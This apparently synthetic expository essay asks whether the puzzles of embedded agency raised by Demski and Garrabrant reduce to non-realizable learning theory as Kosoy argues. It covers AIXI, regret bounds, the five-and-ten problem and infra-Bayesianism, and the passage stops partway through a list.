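# Whether Embedded Agency Reduces to Learning Theory Under Non-Realizability

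## Embedded agents, realizability and regret

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so are robots and decision-making programs, since their hardware obeys the same physics as their surroundings. The standard mathematical theories of rational action describe an agent that sits outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys where those theories stop making sense for embedded agents and argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how such an agent should reason and choose. Demski and Garrabrant wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who has also worked with MIRI, sees many of the same puzzles as symptoms of a gap in learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm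 can learn and how fast.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Both sides take their bearings from AIXI, an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures the agent and its environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes an observation and a reward on the other, and the cycle repeats. The agent doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one, meaning every environment that some computer program could simulate. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. This is Occam's razor in numerical form. AIXI's action at step *k* is then

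$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1\ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program *q* that would print exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* if a universal computer *U* ran it on the agent's actions. The bracket totals the rewards from now until the final step *m*. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which the agent takes the best action at each of its own moves and averages over the environment's possible replies. No computer can run this calculation, even in principle. Hutter offers AIXI as a definition of an intelligent agent and leaves the engineering for later.

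Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic, meaning that they exist apart from their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Hutter's picture is dualistic because the agent and the environment are separate machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so nothing that happens in the environment can damage, copy or rewrite the agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without suspecting that the game is simulating the player.

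AIXI also cannot appear among its own hypotheses, because they include only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. The problem arises even if the agent never thinks about itself. As Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a world that contains another AIXI is also excluded.

Kosoy thinks this problem affects ordinary agents too, not only uncomputable ones. She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it needs more computation than any one of them and ends up "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". The step from "too complex to simulate" to "impossible to learn" is open to challenge. A commenter under a May 2025 essay, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, described a learner with just two hypotheses about a function on graphs. The function gives either the size of the largest group of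 mutually connected points or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both quantities are hard to compute in general, but the learner can find out which hypothesis is true by submitting one fully connected graph with *n* points, because the answer is *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. The replier granted the example but called it contrived, and found it extremely implausible that a class could be broad enough to be useful, feasible to learn, and also contain an exact description of the real universe. That is a judgement about which classes people can build in practice, not a theorem, but it is hard to think of a counterexample that anyone would want to deploy.

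Some idealized agents also escape the exclusion. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace hypotheses about the environment with hypotheses about a "universe" that includes the agent, and use a special mathematical oracle to include the agent in its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter praise an earlier construction of this type but note that it still describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

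### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is unsure only which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. He treats the game as a function from button presses to outcomes and looks for the input that scores highest.

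Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to optimize, only an environment that contains her, and the action she will take is one more fact about it. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it, let alone a list of them to cross off as evidence comes in. She can rebuild herself, for better or worse. And she is made of parts, some of which may start pursuing ends of their own. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of Emmy, and they sort what is missing into four groups of problems:

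- Decision theory: what it means to pick the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models: how to model a world that is larger than the modeller.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can create a smarter successor, or become one, without losing its original goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how to stop an agent's own components from working against it.

"Embedded Agency" warns that the difficulties it lists overlap. For example, a world much bigger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which turns a difficulty about the world's size into one about how she should choose.

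### What a Bayesian learner is guaranteed

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the environment that it can consider. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the true environment. For a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and revises it on the evidence, realizability also requires the true environment to have a prior above zero. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". By a classical theorem on the merging of opinions, the learner's predictions about what it will see then come to match the truth in the long run. This holds only for the actions the learner actually takes, and its beliefs about what would have happened otherwise can stay wrong forever.

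A weaker guarantee needs no realizability at all. Suppose a forecaster pays log(1/*x*) whenever it gave probability *x* to what then happened. With logarithms to base 2, a coin-toss guess costs one bit and a confident correct forecast costs almost nothing. This penalty is the log-loss, and over a whole sequence it adds up to the logarithm of one over the probability that the forecaster gave to the entire sequence. A Bayesian mixture ξ gives a sequence the weighted average of the probabilities that its hypotheses give it. If hypothesis *h* has prior weight *p*, then ξ(sequence) is at least *p* · *h*(sequence), since the other terms in the average cannot be negative. Taking logarithms, as *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) does in three lines, gives

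$$-\log \xi(\text{sequence}) \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{p} \;-\; \log h(\text{sequence})$$

So the mixture loses at most log(1/*p*) more than *h*. A hypothesis with prior weight 1/1,024 can beat the mixture by at most ten bits in total, however long the sequence is. The argument doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Demski and Garrabrant read the hypotheses as experts and the probabilities as trust, and conclude that AIXI does not have to assume a computable world, because in any world its forecasts lose only a bounded amount more than those of any computable forecaster.

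This guarantee is only relative, so keeping pace with the best available expert is little help if all the experts are bad. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a simple example. A learner watches coin flips and assumes a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. The flips actually come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. The learner's estimate for heads is (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). After 31 flips, at the end of a run of heads, the estimate is 22/33, or about 0.67, and the next 32 flips are all tails. After 63 flips it is 22/65, or about 0.34, and the next 64 flips are all heads. The estimate keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds forever, and it is always most wrong as a new block begins. The learner does well compared with the best fixed bias, but every fixed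 bias describes this sequence poorly, even though its pattern is easy to learn.

Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise when no hypothesis is true. Stated probabilities may not match frequencies, estimates of averages or of hidden quantities may be badly off, and the learner may misidentify what causes what. A learner with good log-loss can also still make many classification mistakes. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a problem in which one classifier errs on 20 percent of cases. A Bayesian learner with this classifier in its set still errs on roughly 36 percent or more, however much data it gets. This happens because the set also contains infinitely many bad classifiers. In any finite sample, one of them gets every case right by luck, and the prior falls off too slowly to discount it. The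 construction needs particular priors and data that violate the learner's assumption of uniform noise, and a simple rival method finds the good classifier. The result proves that failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

### Regret

An agent chooses actions as well as making forecasts. Learning theorists judge those actions by regret, which is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what has happened so far.

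The two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, is the standard small example. Say lever A pays one dollar with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.5, and the player does not know this. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines regret after *T* rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

where μ* is the average payout of the better lever and μ(*a*ₜ) that of the lever pulled in round *t*. Over 1,000 rounds, always pulling A earns 600 dollars on average. A player who alternates forever earns 550, a regret of 50, and goes on losing five cents a round for as long as the game lasts. Now take a player who tries each lever 100 times and then sticks with whichever paid more. The 100 pulls of B cost 10 dollars. About one time in thirteen B will have looked at least as good by luck and the player settles on it, which costs another 80 dollars over the remaining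 800 rounds. Expected regret is about 16.

A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret. Useful bounds grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. If the trial period has the right length for the number of rounds, the try-first strategy has a bound of order *T*^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. A strategy that alternates between the levers only until the evidence shows which is better has a bound of order √(*T* log *T*). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds are $10,000 and $1,000, or a cent and a tenth of a cent per round. Both proofs assume that each lever pays from one fixed distribution, which is a small-scale form of realizability, so they don't apply to a machine that predicts which lever the player will pull and pays out on the other.

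The same definition works for any environment. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if there is a single way of acting, adjusted only for how far ahead the agent looks, whose regret approaches zero in every environment in the class as the agent becomes more patient. Kosoy defines learning in this way, so an agent has learned a fact when it behaves as well as the fact allows. AIXI falls short of that standard. It is optimal on average over its prior by construction, but this guarantees little about how well it does in the particular universe it inhabits. Hutter had conceded that no active agent can have a bound like the one for forecasting. One reason is that a single irreversible mistake can deprive an agent of all later reward. Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions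 all assume realizability, and that nobody knows how well AIXI acts without that assumption.

Realizability alone would not be enough either. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that an agent whose hypothesis class contains the truth may still need an impractical amount of experience when its choices play out over many steps. So a learning theory for embedded agents, which has to drop realizability, needs some other structure in its place. Kosoy proposes imprecise hypotheses, which specify some properties of the world and leave the rest open.

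### Solved, dissolved or open

Kosoy's proposal may succeed for some of the puzzles and fail for others, so each needs its own verdict. A puzzle is solved if a formal theory yields the behaviour people wanted from an agent in that situation. It is dissolved if it rests on an assumption that one can drop without losing anything, leaving no question to answer. Otherwise it is open.

A solution must do more than redescribe the puzzle. Demski and Garrabrant consider the suggestion that an agent simply invents its ideas about what would happen if it acted differently. They answer that this "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because real agents do something when they decide, and a theory should be able to describe it. Researchers also differ somewhat on what a solution must achieve. Demski and Garrabrant do not need their answers to run on a computer, whereas Kosoy's first objection to AIXI concerns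 limited computing power. A theorem about an agent with unlimited resources could therefore satisfy Demski and Garrabrant without fully satisfying Kosoy.

Do the puzzles of embedded agency remain when an agent learns with hypotheses that describe only part of its world and we judge its success by regret bounds? If some do, do they require more learning theory or a different kind of foundation?

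## The case that embedded agents need new foundations

Demski and Garrabrant think the difficulty arises before any learning takes place. In their view, the basic operation in most theories of choice stops making sense once the agent is part of its world, and more data cannot fix that. The argument is theirs and not MIRI's, although "the MIRI view" is a convenient name for it. Kosoy was herself a MIRI research associate, and MIRI has since turned to other work.

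### Choosing without a function

Most theories of choice come down to one instruction:

$$\underset{a \,\in\, \text{Actions}}{\arg\max}\; f(a)$$

The function *f* takes an action and returns how good its outcome would be, and arg max picks the action with the highest score. For a gambler who knows the odds on both levers, *f* is 0.6 for lever A and 0.5 for lever B, so arg max picks A. AIXI's formula is a much longer version of this rule.

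Alexei has such a function and Emmy does not. Suppose a full description of her world includes the fact that she turns left. To evaluate turning right, she needs a world where the same Emmy, with the same body and thoughts, turns right, and the description doesn't provide one. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody can yet define optimization for her without a type error, the programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of object.

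The usual repair is to ask which outcomes are likely given the action. The probability of an outcome *o* given an action *a* is

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } a)}{P(a)}$$

If Emmy is certain that she won't take action *a*, both numbers on the right are zero and the fraction is undefined. This certainty is hard to avoid. Standard Bayesian theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and a program's output follows logically from its code and inputs, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own code and inputs knows its own action. Real reasoners don't know everything that follows from their beliefs, but they can still work out what they are about to do, and the fraction is then undefined for every other action.

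### Five dollars or ten

An agent that reasons about itself can also get a perfectly definite answer that is wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs, which in plain words are:

```
Agent A
  Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form
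     "if A takes 5, U pays x; and if A takes 10, U pays y"
     where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
  If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take 5.
  Otherwise, take 10.
```

Universe U
  If A takes 10, pay 10.
  If A takes 5, pay 5.
```

Each program can refer to its own code and to the other's, using a standard trick called quining. The universe pays whatever the agent takes. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the five. This is surprising because one would expect the search to find nothing in favour of the five, so that the agent reaches its last line and takes the ten.

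The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. With □X standing for "X is provable", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The system can therefore prove that statement only when it can prove P anyway, although the statement looks harmless and one might expect a reliable system to accept it for every P.

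Let P be the statement "if A takes 5, U pays 5; and if A takes 10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. A long enough search finds it. In P, *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so the agent takes the five.
2. The universe then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So "if A takes 10, U pays 0" is true as well, and so is the whole of P.
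4. This reasoning relies only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out for itself. It thereby proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P outright. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent has proved is true. By reading the universe's code it can also prove "if A takes 10, U pays 10", and the two statements don't conflict, because A never takes the ten. The agent's mistake is using them to decide. A logical "if" only rules out certain combinations of facts, but the agent needs a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if it did something it will not do. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious, and they use "spurious counterfactuals" for the same failure in agents that don't rely on proofs. They add that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't help, because the agent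 has to imagine something logically impossible, such as a program that returns 5 returning 10.

They also admit that they "slightly cheated". Their agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default, and this asymmetry produces the result. A fairer agent would search for any proof about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and take whichever action the first proof favours. That agent takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But this fix is fragile. If the universe behaves identically but is made harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so eventually the agent finds the spurious proof first.

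### Why more thinking does not help

The original agent does worse when it has more time to search for proofs. A version that stops searching before it finds the spurious proof takes the ten. Once the agent takes the five, its own behaviour makes the proof correct, and it never learns what it would have received for taking the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why the problem would remain in practice, though people often suggest that it would disappear because no agent can be sure its hardware will work. First, an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can reason the same way within that 95 percent. Second, a little doubt avoids division by zero but doesn't make the resulting number sensible. For example, suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers what would happen if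 it went right, it pictures a broken agent doing other harmful things, so it goes left. If that is why it always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong, even though every probability is well defined.

Forcing the agent to experiment works better. Under epsilon-exploration, an agent takes every action with at least some small probability. It must not be able to tell when it is about to experiment, or it could treat experiments as a separate kind of situation and never apply what it learns from them to ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. An agent that follows this rule through many similar choices will sometimes take the ten, receive ten dollars and correct its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, with a caveat about realizability. Their claim that learning cannot remove the error is therefore true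 of the proof-searching agent, which never gathers data about the ten, but not of every learner.

Their better objection is that an experiment may measure the wrong thing. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's code. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even when sure of getting away with it. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft may go unpredicted or seem like an anomaly not worth punishing. The agent's data will then show that stealing is profitable. But if the agent has a policy of stealing, the interviewer can predict the theft and will not hire it. The payoff depends on whether the action was predictable, and random trials only sample the unpredictable case. This example is much harder for a learning theory to handle than the two banknotes.

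Demski and Garrabrant suspect that the right answers look obvious only from outside. Anyone who writes down the five-and-ten problem and then tests different agents has already divided the world into an agent and a universe with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". Emmy can't do this from inside the world because she can't observe how it would have responded to a different Emmy.

Their worry also applies to regret. Calculating regret requires knowing how much reward the world would have given the best policy, and this is again a function that takes the agent as its input. A regret bound may still be a good standard for judging Emmy, but it assumes a separation between agent and environment that she lacks.

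Humans rarely get stuck this way. If someone who knows she will take the ten is asked what would have to be true for her to take the five, she might say that she would have to be blind. Her answer is absurd but harmless, because it still makes the five look bad. The formal agent is instead sure that it will take the five, and its absurd belief makes the ten look bad. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making involves something nobody has yet described.

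### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

The second argument is that even if Emmy stops trying to prove things about herself and learns from experience instead, none of her hypotheses is true. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a Bayesian learner's beliefs can then oscillate forever. They don't give an example, but this can happen with just a fair coin and two hypotheses.

Say the learner thinks that the coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and starts with even odds between the two. Heads are twice as likely under the first hypothesis, so every head doubles the odds in its favour and every tail halves them:

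$$\text{odds} = 2^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

After 100 flips of a fair coin, one side leads by ten or more in over a third of cases, which gives odds of at least 1,024 to 1 for the hypothesis that favors that side. But with probability 1, the lead keeps returning to zero and eventually passes every limit in both directions. The learner therefore becomes almost certain of one wrong hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever, with larger swings as it sees more data. The bounded-loss guarantee still holds, since the learner never loses more than one bit in total compared with the better hypothesis, but it is little use to an agent whose choices depend on which way the coin is biased.

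A learner whose hypotheses are all wrong can still settle on one of them instead of oscillating. If the coin landed heads 51 percent of the time, heads would eventually pull ahead for good and the learner would settle on the two-thirds hypothesis, which is the less wrong of the two. Beliefs swing forever only if the hypotheses are equally bad or the world keeps changing. The world keeps changing, for example, when the coin lands in alternating blocks of heads and tails that double in length. After 31 flips the odds are 2,048 to 1 for the heads-leaning hypothesis, and after 63 they are about two million to one for its rival. An embedded agent's world also keeps changing, partly in response to the agent, so this kind of failure is not far-fetched.

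Better hypotheses cannot solve the problem for beliefs about mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough mathematical theory. A prior that a computer can use therefore contains no fully correct hypothesis about mathematics, and if a learner updates it on one proved theorem after another, its probabilities can swing wildly. Garrabrant and colleagues designed a method called logical induction to avoid this. Ordinary learning is affected too, because a learner gives a hypothesis credit for what it predicted, and it cannot do this without working out what the hypothesis implies. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of this part of the survey, compares this difficulty to not knowing which side of a pair of scales to put a weight on.

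Demski and Garrabrant agree that being approximately Bayesian, with approximately right hypotheses, is one aspect of realistic agency. But they don't think it is all that real agents need, as a practical person might argue, because embedded agents must also solve several problems "different in kind" from it. Kosoy has to refute this claim, which they support with examples and not a theorem.

### One problem or four

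Demski and Garrabrant insist that their four groups of problems are parts of one problem, so patching each group separately would not address the underlying problem.

The would-be security guard could adopt Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, and a plan that includes stealing looks bad to someone who still has to pass the interview. But the earlier self must foresee every situation that could arise. A Bayesian whose prior already contains every possibility can do this. Emmy is too small to have such a prior, so her problem of how to choose becomes a problem of how to model the world. The earlier self also has more options to compare. An agent with two actions and twenty possible observations has only two options once it has observed something, but beforehand it has 2²⁰ complete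 plans, over a million.

Emmy could consider new possibilities as she thinks of them. She would then no longer be doing Bayesian updating, and the classic argument for Bayesian updating is that without it an agent's choices on Monday can work against its choices on Tuesday. This gives her reason to wonder whether she can trust her future self, which is a problem of robust delegation. Since she can't work everything out in advance, she also has to split problems into parts or search for solutions she doesn't fully understand. Either method can produce components with aims of their own, which is the problem of subsystem alignment.

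The example shows that a solution in one group has to be compatible with the others, but not that one idea will provide the solutions for every group. Some items on the list don't seem to need embeddedness, since a dualistic agent could also discover that its goals refer to objects that don't exist in its best new theory of the world.

A non-researcher on MIRI's staff drew a more hopeful lesson from the overlap. They saw the survey as a collection of places where current theories of reasoning and choice fail, and thought embeddedness mattered mainly because so many of these failures have it in common. To them, this suggested that the problems may share a cause, in which case one deep enough insight into embedded reasoning could solve many of them at once. They acknowledged that Garrabrant might see it differently. Demski and Garrabrant do describe embedded agency as a central mystery, and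 the individual puzzles as ways to approach it.

Not everyone in the field expects such an insight. The essay *We are confused about agency* argues that probability theory, game theory, learning theory and related fields already supply most of the concepts needed. It compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and many separate mechanisms, and sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. One commenter answered that the anomalies in expected-utility theory are clues to a better theory, much as puzzles about space and time were before Einstein. Another comment was that a good theory of limited agents should turn into the existing theory of unlimited ones as the limits are removed. The essay's author replied that any clean theory would have to pass this test, but that the test is no evidence that such a theory exists. This seems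 right. Even so, the essay makes an exception for Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel, whom it describes as tackling the general confusion directly and being very good at it. So Kosoy shares Demski and Garrabrant's belief in a common root but disagrees with them about what it is.

### What would count as an answer

Demski and Garrabrant describe their list as largely a reworking of an earlier research agenda, which is more explicit about what a solution should look like. In that agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask for a precise statement of the problem an intelligent system is meant to solve and reasons to expect a practical system to solve it. They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the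 last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all continuations and works backwards from the results. No computer can build the whole tree, but Shannon's description explains what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for intelligence in general.

For learning, Soares and Fallenstein break the first demand into three questions, which are what possible worlds an agent should consider, how it should favour simpler ones, and how a theorist should score its performance. Theorists can already answer these for a learner outside its world. It should consider every computable environment and give more weight to shorter programs, and they should score it on its predictions. An embedded agent should consider only worlds that contain it, and Soares and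 Fallenstein had no formal account of which worlds those are or of what simplicity means among them.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the answer has to work from the agent's own position. They reject a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring for this reason. It measures an agent's intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer outside reality who chooses which agent to put in it, and Emmy can't consult such a designer. They want a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations as strong as those Bayesian theory gives agents outside it. A complete theory would also cover how such an agent evaluates actions it knows it won't take, when it can trust a successor, and how it keeps its own parts working toward its goals.

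"Embedded Agency" uses the example of an agent passing up a ten-dollar bill to show that something is wrong with the basic concepts, not to predict that future AI systems will do this. It argues that it would be bad if people still relied on those concepts when building powerful AI. But it leaves aside whether AI developers need these particular insights, and presents the work as closer to science than to engineering.

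MIRI's leaders Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up its Agent Foundations team, grew pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave to continue as independent researchers. This pessimism about timing doesn't bear on whether embedded agents need new foundations.

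Demski's own emphasis has also shifted, and he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE and describes his question as when one "boundedly rational learning-theoretic process" should come to trust another. He models human scientific progress as the first learner and AI progress as the second. This language is closer to Kosoy's than the 2019 survey's was, although his learners use logical induction rather than imprecise hypotheses. But he has not concluded that the foundations are in place. In another MATS profile, he writes that fundamental unknowns remain about how one agent can trust another, and that even an agent's trust in itself is a difficult case. He adds that experience may be a poor guide where other agents are involved, because they can break otherwise reliable patterns and often do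 so on purpose.

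## Kosoy's case that the puzzles are learning problems

Kosoy thinks that Emmy struggles mainly because describing the world takes more computing power than Emmy has, and that she would struggle in much the same way if a wall separated her from it. Learning theorists already study learners whose every hypothesis is too simple to describe the world, though they know much less about learners of this kind that act than about those that only predict.

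Kosoy makes this case in her 2018 research agenda, its 2023 successor, some interviews and a few written exchanges, including one with Demski. Her most direct remark about embedded agency by name comes from 2021, when she told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that it is "closely related to non-realizability". She added that she had a programme for applying infra-Bayesianism to it. Infra-Bayesianism is the theory of learning and acting with imprecise hypotheses that she developed with Appel. "Closely related" is vague, and she has explained the relation in more than one way.

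### Why the true world is out of reach

In 2018 Kosoy described her starting point as an apparent paradox: an agent's hypotheses must be simpler to compute than the agent, but the universe must be more complex than the agent.

The limit on hypotheses arises because the agent has to work with all of them. If a robot can carry out a million steps of calculation before each move and consults a thousand hypotheses, it can spend an average of a thousand steps on each. A single hypothesis that took a million steps would leave none for the rest. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that each hypothesis typically needs a nearly optimal policy that the agent can feasibly find, which usually means that the agent can feasibly simulate the hypothesis too. The learner with the function on graphs is an exception, though a contrived one.

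If the robot is part of the world it is trying to learn, a complete simulation of that world has to reproduce the robot's own million steps along with everything else, and a thousand-step hypothesis can't do this by brute force. Other robots of the same kind cause the same problem. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, Alice enters an infinite loop. A powerful agent can include a weaker one among its hypotheses, but two equally powerful agents usually cannot include each other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this problem with reflective oracles, idealized devices that let agents predict one another. Kosoy objects that all the agents must use the same oracle, as if someone had designed them together.

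A shortcut might still predict the robot without retracing its steps. Kosoy's reply is that an agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite. One can make this exact for a forecaster of binary digits. Build a sequence against it by writing 1 whenever the forecaster, having seen the digits so far, gives 1 a probability below one half, and writing 0 otherwise. Whichever digit appears, the forecaster gave it a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit on every digit. Suppose the forecaster is a Bayesian mixture that includes this very sequence among its hypotheses, with prior weight *p*. The bounded-loss guarantee then says that it never loses more than log(1/*p*) bits in total, so for every number of digits *n*

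$$n \;\le\; \text{loss after } n \text{ digits} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

With *p* = 1/1,024 this fails at the eleventh digit. A smaller weight only delays the contradiction, so the sequence cannot be in the class. But anyone who can run the forecaster can produce the sequence by reversing its preferred guess each time. A world that can contain a copy of the forecaster and something that reverses its guesses can therefore contain a sequence the forecaster will never learn to predict.

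The argument shows that no learner can make its hypothesis class large enough to be safe from every environment that would contradict its predictions. Most of the world isn't set up to do this, so the difficulty becomes practical only when the environment contains other agents or a predictor.

Kosoy thinks the problem is that Bayesian agents are dogmatic. All their hypotheses are easy to compute, so they assign probability 1 to the world being easy to compute, when it isn't. Spreading belief over more hypotheses doesn't help, because an average of many forecasts the agent can compute is itself a forecast it can compute.

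What is realizable depends on the learner. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy noted in 2020 that with enough computing power, a human mind could become realizable for a learning algorithm while the world at large remained far from it. Learning theorists have a rich theory of non-realizable learning for classification and step-by-step prediction. They lack a comparable theory for reinforcement learning, the study of agents whose actions have later consequences, which is where Kosoy thinks embedded agents belong.

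### What the puzzles have in common

Reflection is the easiest case. An agent that wants to improve itself has to think about itself, but it can't have a perfect model of itself. Kosoy told Filan that one can view this as a special case of non-realizability.

She said the same about Newcomb-like problems, in which the environment contains a predictor of the agent's choices. Filan had summed up infra-Bayesianism as meant to help agents behave sensibly in worlds they can't fully describe and make good decisions when facing predictors. Kosoy answered that dealing with predictors is a special case of dealing with such worlds. For example, the security guard's interviewer can simulate the applicant by reading the applicant's code. If the applicant tried to simulate the interviewer, that simulation would have to include a simulation of the applicant, and so on. So none of the applicant's hypotheses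 describes the interviewer exactly, and ordinary guarantees don't cover how well the applicant will do.

In 2018 Kosoy extended the idea to a more literal kind of embeddedness. A computer affects its surroundings just by running, apart from its intended outputs, and the standard picture of an agent with fixed inputs and outputs ignores this. Kosoy suggested that an agent could learn a model that leaves these side effects unspecified, so that the model isn't wrong about them. The agent could then use a rough boundary between itself and the world, represented as rough in its model, instead of needing a more accurate one.

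In all these cases the true world is outside the learner's class, which explains why the usual theorems don't apply. A reduction also has to show that an agent with a guarantee for such worlds would make the choices people think it should, and this takes separate work, especially in the cases with predictors.

### A clean boundary would not help

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, began a summary of infra-Bayesianism for the Alignment Newsletter with embedded agency. He wrote that its central problem is the lack of a clean separation between agent and environment, so the agent has to reason about a larger environment that contains it. Kosoy accepted this as one way to motivate the theory. But she pointed out that even an agent with a clean boundary could be unable to model its environment precisely, and necessarily is if the environment contains other agents as complex as itself. Shah agreed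 and said he had left this out to keep the story simple.

To illustrate her point, suppose Alexei plays his video game online against people as clever as he is. He is still outside the game, but he can no longer hold all of it in his head, because it now includes the decisions of minds like his own. In Demski and Garrabrant's story, Alexei has an easy life because he is outside his world and because that world is small. Kosoy's reply to Shah separates these reasons and attributes most of the difficulty of embedded agency to the world's size.

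This both helps and limits her case. If size alone can cause the failures, a theory of embeddedness as such may address the wrong problem. But when Alexei plays online, the game still can't rewrite his brain, and some function still maps his button presses to outcomes, even if he can't compute it. Neither is true for Emmy. A remedy for size would make her about as well off as Alexei is among his online rivals, and someone would still have to argue that no important problem remained.

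### A narrow thesis and a broad one

People who say that the puzzles reduce to learning theory could mean a narrow thesis or a broad one. The narrow thesis is that the puzzles all come from non-realizability, and that a good theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses would deal with them. The broad thesis is that they are problems for learning theory as a whole, including parts that nobody has developed yet.

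Kosoy states the narrow thesis for puzzles about reflection, predictors, and agents that try to model each other. In the 2021 interview she said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" about predictors, then corrected this to a very large class of them. She had been more careful in 2018. That year's agenda lists four supposed flaws in AIXI: its exclusion of agents as complex as itself, traps, its dualism, and its trouble with decision-theoretic paradoxes. She links the dualism mostly to traps, because one can model anything that destroys the agent or rewrites its code as a move into a state the agent can't leave. Her working hypothesis was that a theory of agents that cannot model their whole world would go a long way towards solving or dissolving these problems, with help from value learning and an account of self-modification.

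By 2023 the list was longer. Kosoy complains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people often confuse the agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which is only one part of it, and she names five main problems:

- Limited computing power. The agents with proved guarantees that a computer can run handle only very simple kinds of world.
- Guarantees for the actual environment, and not just on average over a prior. Traps get in the way of these, and so do worlds that are easy to describe but slow to learn, and so does non-realizability.
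- Values about things the agent doesn't observe, such as how many people have malaria.
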